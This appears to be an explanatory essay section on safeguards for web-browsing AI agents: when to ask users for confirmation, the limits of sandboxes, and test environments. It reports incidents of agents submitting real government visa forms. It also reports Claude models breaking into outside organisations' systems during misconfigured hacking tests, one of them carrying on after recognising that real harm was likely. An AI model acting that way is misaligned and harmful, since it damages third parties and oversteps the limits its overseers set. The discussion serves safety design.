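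A strict rule that the agent must ask before sending any information would interrupt the user dozens of times in an afternoon, because even a search sends information. People who have approved thirty harmless searches may approve the next request without reading it. The rule would also miss some changes, because a few sites act as soon as someone opens a link, for instance to cancel a subscription. Each question would be more useful if the agent asked only at the last step before an order or message goes out, and showed the user exactly what it was about to send. But it can be hard to tell which step is the last, for example when a button is marked "Continue".

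### Sandboxes and their limits

A sandbox is an environment kept closed so that an agent's actions can't affect anyone outside. It lets developers find mistakes before the agent reaches real users.

In May and August 2026, Claude agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department's real website. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that this happened after practice environments failed to load. None of the applications had been processed when they were discovered, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). A practice form and a real one can look identical on the screen, so whether anyone will act on the form is part of the state hidden from the agent.

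Falsely telling an agent that it is in a sandbox can make matters worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the models had a real connection.

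A wrong model of the environment explains only part of this. When Anthropic later edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely but still carried out the attack, so better prediction alone would not have prevented it. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything, and notes that the models sometimes tried to stop the task.

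Cutting off internet access is the more dependable protection, because an agent whose practice site fails to load then gets an error message instead of the real site. After the incidents involving the false tip and the visa forms, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

A fully closed sandbox has a different weakness because it leaves out much of what makes live websites difficult. The copied shop in VisualWebArena has no other customers competing for the last item and no bank that might refuse a card. Its pages stay the same until a researcher changes them. An agent can score well there without ever dealing with a payment that may or may not have gone through.

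The company that runs a website can build a much better copy than an outside developer, who has only the pages, because the company has the server's code and can fill the databases with invented customers. Many payment companies already give programmers test card numbers that go through the whole checkout without charging anyone. Similar test accounts would let agents practise the final click on the site's real software, but each website's owner would have to set them up.
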